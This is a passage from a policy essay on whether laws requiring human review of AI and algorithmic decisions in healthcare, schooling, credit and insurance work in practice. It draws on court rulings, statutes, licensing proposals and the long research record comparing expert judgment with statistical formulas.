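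The word "solely" appears to allow the evasion that worried California's nurses, because almost any human approval might take a decision outside the rule. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities try to prevent this by not counting a token review. They expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. On this reading, the sixty unread reports are automated decisions even though a person signed them.

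In August 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported that Ofqual did not believe its A-level model made automated decisions, because teachers and exam board officers took part. The student ranked third in her class had good reason to doubt this, since the model had settled her grade.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, which estimated how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

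The court worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the decision. The bank could say its employee had decided, though he didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing. A patient could face the same problem if her hospital relied on a cancer-risk score from an outside supplier. If the ruling extends to such cases, the supplier would owe her an explanation even though a radiologist signed the report.

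The ruling leaves open how strongly someone must rely on a score. As with radiologists, a high rate of agreement does not show how strongly a lender's reviewer relies on the score. It would be more informative to check whether the reviewer ever departed from the score when it was wrong or when the applicant supplied facts it had left out.

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The new test is clearer than "solely" because it depends on what the person contributed, but without such regulations it gives little guidance on whether a radiologist who opened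 each image for five seconds was meaningfully involved.

Failing the UK test no longer makes most automated decisions unlawful, which limits the test's importance. The organisation must then tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use health data. When software marks a pupil's essay, these safeguards would give the pupil much of what an exam candidate needs from a person, provided the mark is significant enough for them to apply.

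Both the EU and UK tests give a hospital or school an incentive to add a reviewer, because the organisation has extra duties only if the review was not real. The person affected is poorly placed to show this, because the logs of how long the reviewer spent belong to the organisation and a patient will rarely think to ask for them.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act starts earlier, with the design of the system and the choice of the people who supervise it. Under Article 14, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority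 and support.

The EU AI Act covers much of the AI that now advises or replaces people in medicine and teaching. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the device, as it does for most diagnostic software. In education, the Act covers systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning, assign students to a level or monitor tests for cheating.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Until August 2028, a hospital does not have to show that the radiologist's supervision of the software meets the Act's standard.

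Her hospital could probably meet much of that standard on paper already. Her software has a button to reject a draft, the hospital has trained her, and nobody has forbidden her to disagree. The Act does not specify how many minutes she must have per scan, so her case would depend on whether "support" includes enough time. It should, because a reject button is useless if she has no time to look at the image. The Act's treatment of automation bias is weaker still, since even the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse when the AI's output was wrong.

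Article 14 is much more specific about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No comparable rule applies to a cancer diagnosis, perhaps because two separate readings would cost a hospital a great deal. But an inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match far more easily than whether one person was "aware" of her bias.

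### Insurers that refuse to pay

Several US states have written a narrower rule for health insurers, which can use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's 2024 law, SB 1120, requires an insurer's AI to work from the patient's own history and circumstances, and forbids it to replace a health care provider's decision. Washington bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care, and requires a qualified professional to make the final refusal, according to the email company Paubox. Utah requires professionals to use independent medical judgment, and Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually. Texas has the broadest wording, barring automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly".

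These laws mostly restrict refusals, so an insurer can let AI approve a claim with no human involved. Treating the two differently is reasonable, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal may leave the patient without treatment. With prescription renewals, a wrong approval is more dangerous than a wrong refusal, because it can harm the patient directly, and a patient who is wrongly refused usually goes to a doctor.

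Requiring a doctor's name on each refusal may still achieve very little. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used a system that matched diagnoses to approved tests, which was much simpler than today's AI. A licensed doctor signed every refusal, but at the reported speed could hardly have read the claim. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for routine tests and reviewed claims only after treatment.

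Arizona's requirement of individual review is the most useful response to this, because a regulator can compare the number of refusals with the hours the medical director worked. The Texas wording raises the same problem as California's March draft, although it looks stricter. If a doctor reads an AI summary before refusing a claim, the AI may have "partly" made the decision, even if she then spends an hour on the file.

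### Can a law require people to do what they can't?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks most of these rules rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they prescribed human oversight without evidence that people could provide it. Some banned solely automated decisions, some required a person to keep discretion, and others required meaningful human input. All three approaches depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments show they often can't do.

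Green argues that rules requiring a person to check an algorithm fail to help and also do harm. A faulty system becomes easier to adopt once its buyer can say that a person checks it, and that person then takes the blame for its errors. He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

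Legislators are aware of the problem. Bonta cited an experiment in which a biased AI model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73 to 62 per cent, and concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". Yet the law she passed protects clinicians' ability to judge, and the clinicians in that experiment could already reject the model's advice.

Green's evidence is strongest against routine checking, but some of these laws also give people a right to have a person reconsider a decision. When a refused borrower or a pupil with a surprising grade uses this right, the reviewer has a single case, a specific complaint and often information the system never had. Experiments in which doctors approve or reject a series of AI outputs don't show that people do badly at this kind of review. The right could therefore be worth keeping even if a duty to have a person approve every decision is not.

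This reply works only for people who know that something has gone wrong. A refused borrower finds out at once, but a patient wrongly told that her lung spot is harmless has no reason to contest the report, and by the time she does, the cancer may have spread. She depends on the routine check, and Green's demand for evidence seems right there. Regulators could apply that demand under California's new law without amending the law. To show that it had taken reasonable steps, a hospital could place scans with known cancers among the sixty, each with a draft that describes the cancer as harmless, and report how many its radiologists caught at their usual pace.

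## Can replacing human judgment be the more responsible choice?

Suppose a hospital mixes scans of known cancers into its radiologists' work and finds that they introduce more errors into the software's reports than they correct. If it keeps them as reviewers, every report will still carry a doctor's name, but some patients will have cancers missed that the software had found. The case for replacing human judgment is that people responsible for others should use the method that harms the fewest of them, even if nobody then judges each case.

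### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were arguing about this long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with fixed formulas as ways to predict, from the same facts about a person, outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He admitted "defects and ambiguities" in this evidence (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

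In one study, clinicians remained less accurate than a simple formula even after seeing its answers. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, describe research by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and classed each as psychotic or neurotic. The clinicians were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them 67 per cent. A formula that added and subtracted five test scores was right 70 per cent of the time. Clinicians who then received the formula's answers generally improved, but none matched it, so all of them would have been more accurate if they had followed it every time.

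Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, so the formula is still the better choice if it costs less. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones. Experts also did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, even though this should have given them an advantage.

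In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl concluded from this record that it is unethical to knowingly use the less accurate of two methods when the forecast matters to someone's life.

In most of these studies, people had already gathered the facts that the formula combined. Kuncel (2013) reports that reviews consistently find people good at collecting information but worse at combining it into a decision. A recent study in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues fits this pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, OpenAI's o1-preview model gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67 per cent of 76 real emergency cases, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two senior doctors. The model worked from triage notes, so a person had already decided what to ask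 and what to write down.

### The broken leg

Meehl knew that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg and his cast won't fit in a cinema seat. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is easy to verify, almost settles the outcome, and is too rare for the formula to have included it.

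Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones. If a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts right, an expert who correctly reverses 4 forecasts because of real exceptions raises the total to 904. But if she also reverses 50 forecasts for people who merely seem unusual, and the formula is as accurate for them as for everyone else, she corrects 5 forecasts and spoils 45, and the total falls to 864.

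Such mistakes are natural because every patient is unusual in some way, and a doctor can nearly always explain why the difference might matter. She also gets little feedback. If she cancels a biopsy and the patient stays well, she may think she was right, although the biopsy might not have harmed him either.

A hospital could ask doctors who override the software to name a fact the software didn't have. "The spot is a scar from last year's operation" would qualify, but "he doesn't strike me as a cancer patient" would not. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that experts who overrode formulas less often might outperform the formulas, though nobody had studied this properly.

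Current AI systems also leave fewer exceptions like the broken leg for people to catch. Meehl's formulas could use only the facts they were built for, whereas a doctor can type "he had surgery there last year" into a language model and ask it to reconsider. But somebody still has to notice the fact. Gulf News' *Dubai’s health chief* reports an example from Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, who heads the Dubai Health Authority. A doctor asks a man whether he has chest pain, and he says no. A transcription tool records the same "no" whether he means it, his face suggests otherwise, or his wife interrupts to say he is in denial.

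### Could doctors make good AI worse?

In an August 2026 *JAMA* article on language models, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla predicted that AI alone would probably outperform both doctors and doctors with AI at five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They also claimed, as quoted in *Medical Economics*, that people who stay in the loop to correct AI's errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". This is correct whenever reviewers spoil more answers than they correct. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies and found that this happened in four, while review helped in the other three.

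According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, AMA chief executive John Whyte objects that many of the studies behind the essay were simulations and that some don't support its conclusion. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the prediction concerns the next four years. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI will stop improving, but it doesn't show that success with written cases will carry over to patients, as the essay's argument requires.

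Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, would profit if it were right. Neal runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI, and Vinod founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, answers that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend. Doctors also have an income to protect. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to want independent trials.

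### When the alternative is no care

The argument from access is that AI can be the more responsible choice for people who can't see a doctor, even if it isn't better than one. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician, writes in the Los Angeles Times that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing" because of costs and a shortage of doctors. He describes a diabetic who has gone months without seeing a specialist, and bladder infections that reach the kidneys because nobody treated them in time. He also reports that one in three Americans now asks chatbots about symptoms.

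Diabetic eye screening shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs treatment. An AI examination with the accuracy of IDx-DR would find about 174 of them if everyone took it. If the clinic referred all 1,000 to a specialist and only 22 per cent went, as in the ACCESS trial, even a specialist who never made a mistake would find about 44. The AI could be much less accurate than the specialist and still save more people's sight.

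The comparison is less favourable when patients must describe their own symptoms. TecnoAndroid cites research from February 2026 in which most patients could not communicate well enough with language models to benefit from the medical information the models could provide. A photograph of the retina avoids that problem, but a patient who describes chest pain poorly to a chatbot could be falsely reassured and stay at home when they would otherwise have gone to hospital.

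Zikry discloses that he works for Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to provide medical care. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants states to license such companies, also bases its case on access to care. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute, according to AP. Its health policy director says opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. This is too dismissive, since doctors have also named specific risks. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board but told AP he was speaking only for himself, pointed out that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

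The argument from access also justifies replacement only for people who can't see a doctor. A clinic may introduce AI for patients who can't get an appointment and then use it to employ fewer doctors, so that patients who could once choose to see a doctor no longer can. The physician Robert Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class", according to the text of the *JAMA* essay on Khosla Ventures' website. Even so, AI-only care is better than no care. A state could keep the benefit and reduce the danger by first allowing autonomous systems only where waiting times exceed a set limit.

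### Separate jobs

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should have separate roles, so that doctors don't have to check all of the AI's work. The AI could assemble the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or the radiologist could read the scan first and have the AI write the report. The hospital could also divide the cases, giving routine scans to the AI and difficult ones to radiologists.

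Under the last arrangement, the radiologist who had ten minutes for sixty drafts might instead spend that time on the ten most doubtful scans. She would have a minute for each, which is still too short but six times what she had before. The other fifty reports would go out without her name. Patients would know that no doctor had read them, and the hospital would have to answer for that decision instead of relying on her signature.

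Someone must still decide which scans are routine, and nobody will look at a scan that shows cancer if the software classifies it as normal with high confidence. The breast-screening trials reduced this risk by having one radiologist read every scan, but this made the saving smaller. Trainees would also see fewer normal scans. They need to see many of these to recognise an abnormal one, so they would have to practise more on old scans.

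### What greater accuracy can and cannot fix

A system can be better than human judgment on average but much worse for some people. Suppose radiologists correctly diagnose 95 per cent of patients, whether or not their lungs are scarred. The software correctly diagnoses 78 per cent of patients with scarred lungs, who make up one in twenty, and 98 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 patients, switching to the software reduces errors from 50 to 30, but among the 50 with scarred lungs, it raises them from two or three to 11. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found this kind of disparity in AI systems for chest X-rays. The systems more often wrongly classed patients as healthy if they were Black, female or on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes.

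Better software could solve this problem, and until then a hospital could send images of scarred lungs to radiologists. Both remedies require testing the software separately for each group. Doctors may also treat some groups worse, but this is harder to discover because one doctor sees too few patients for a reliable comparison.

Another objection is that one system repeats its errors wherever people use it. If two radiologists each miss 10 per cent of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, a patient with cancer who gets a second opinion has a 1 per cent chance of being missed by both. If the same software replaces both radiologists and also misses 10 per cent, her chance is still 10 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of firms can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even one that is more accurate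 than each firm's own method.

A developer who finds a fault in a widely used system can correct it everywhere, faster than anyone could retrain every radiologist. Greater accuracy makes errors rarer, but the same error can still occur wherever the system is used. Using several different systems would help only if they made different mistakes, and the three language models that marked psychology assignments usually erred in the same direction.

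Patients can also ask a doctor for her reasons. Meehl's formulas are fairly easy to explain, because anyone can see which scores they added, whereas an expert may invent reasons afterwards. A language model produces fluent reasons that may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers may eventually fix that, but a patient who asks why may also want somebody to take responsibility for the decision. Parsons and Rodman, two physicians, argue that AI cannot accept risk or own the outcome, however accurate it becomes (*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, UVA Research News, 2026). A company can accept some of this responsibility by investigating an error and paying for it, but a more accurate model can't do that for the company.

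Accuracy does least to answer the objection that people may have a claim to a human decision. A human judge can hear a defendant's plea and knows what it would mean to lose years of one's life. A lower error rate doesn't satisfy someone who thinks he is owed such a judge, because his complaint isn't about errors. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) finds the arguments for a right to a human decision weak and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better.

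Huq is persuasive about the lung spot, because a patient who wants to know whether she has cancer gains nothing from a less accurate reading by someone who understands her fear. He is less persuasive about whether she should have the biopsy or whether a school should expel a pupil. Those decisions depend partly on what matters to the person affected, and no later test will show who was right. Parsons and Rodman similarly concede that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but they want people to remain accountable for treatment. Danaher would add that a machine can sometimes spare people from having to make a tragic choice.

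A patient may also prefer to give up this claim, for example to get a prescription today instead of next month. But her choice is free only if she could actually have seen a doctor.

### What patients and the public want

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Surveys suggest many people would not. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 US adults, 60 per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Yet 65 per cent would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, and more people expected AI to reduce doctors' mistakes than to increase them.

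These answers date from the month after ChatGPT's release and may have changed. People also don't always do what they tell pollsters, and many now consult chatbots. Someone may prefer a doctor but use a chatbot because it is free and available at midnight.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) looked for the cause of this reluctance in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment and described the human and computer versions as equally accurate. About 40 per cent signed up when a person would do the assessment and 26 per cent when a computer would. Further experiments suggested that people expect a machine to overlook what is unique about them. Resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision.

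Patients thus seem to believe that they are exceptions, like the man with the broken leg. Most are not, and a doctor who too readily agrees that they are may treat them worse. But their preference matters, because a patient who distrusts a diagnosis may not take the tablets. A clinic could respond by asking each patient what is unusual about her case and showing her how the system used the answer.

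### Licensing the system instead of checking each answer

Someone has to decide when a system is good enough to work alone. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose licensing AI much as states license doctors. A system would first pass a version of the national board examinations, then work under supervision in selected hospitals, as doctors do in a residency. The licence would list what the system may do, for which patients and with how much independence, and each hospital could restrict the system further. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence.

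Liability would depend on how independently the system works, according to a table from the paper in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*. The supervising clinician and her institution would be liable for a system with a restricted licence or a high-risk function. Developers would become liable as systems gained autonomy, for instance in lower-risk work. This is reasonable for unsupervised work, but when work is supervised it could leave the radiologist liable for drafts she had no time to read, unless the licence also limited how many she had to approve.

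Under licensing, people judge the system as a whole instead of each case. A board can then look for faults that show up only across thousands of patients. But yearly tests are too infrequent for a company that changes its model every month, and the company could train the model to pass them. It might also be hard to revoke a licence in a district where the system is the only care available.

People who disagree about autonomous AI can agree that it should be licensed. Penn LDI reports that Emanuel and Wachter have endorsed licensing together with Alon Bergman, although Wachter thinks Emanuel's *JAMA* essay undervalues what doctors do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments. An editorial on the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, lists two difficulties: defining the responsible parties and finding regulators with enough expertise. One company may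 build the underlying model and another adapt it, so it isn't obvious which should hold the licence.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would license companies that provide medical care through AI. A company whose AI treats a patient would owe her the same standard of care as a human provider and would have to carry malpractice insurance. AP reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced licensing bills, many of them based on this template. The model bill is clearer than Doctronic's terms of service about who is responsible for harm.

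Other parts of it favour companies. New licensees would work under a provisional licence for up to two years, during which a state would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. The cap would therefore apply when the evidence of safety was weakest. If the licensing board missed its deadline, a company could get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the requirements. Patients of a supervised system could ask for a human review but might have to pay for it, so this right would do little for people who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a doctor.

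The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs. The system would need authorisation under a state statute and approval, clearance or authorisation from the FDA, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*, which lists the bill as still in committee. The FDA told AP that it had not authorised any AI chatbots, so Doctronic's would not qualify at present. The bill only amends the definition of a practitioner, so courts would have to apply existing liability law to a prescriber that nobody can sue.

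Abu Dhabi's health department published its AI Clinician Framework in October 2026 and describes it as the first of its kind in the world. Regulators would assess a system separately for each clinical activity and require stronger evidence for a wider scope (WAM's *The Department of Health* (2026)). The framework governs research for now, and later policies will define which activities a system could perform and what evidence it needs. Physician oversight and accountability apply at every level, so a doctor would remain answerable for even the most capable system. It is unclear from the announcement whether the doctor would have to review each decision.

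| Proposal | What gets permission to practise | Who would answer for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system, for listed functions | The supervising clinician and institution at first; the developer as autonomy grows |
| Cicero Institute | The company that runs the AI service | The company and its insurer, with some damages capped during the provisional period |
| H.R. 238 | An AI system that a state and the FDA have authorised to prescribe | Whoever is liable under existing law |
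| Abu Dhabi | An AI system, activity by activity, once later policies allow it | A physician, at every level |

Utah has let an AI system start work before setting such a standard. Bressman told AP that "we have crossed a threshold" by giving something like a medical license to something that is not human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but thinks the state should have required data on renewals before the pilot began instead of collecting them afterwards. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook". This criticism is fair for the later phases, when the AI acts first. In phase one, a doctor approves each renewal, which is roughly the supervised residency Bressman recommends, but without the examination that should come before it.
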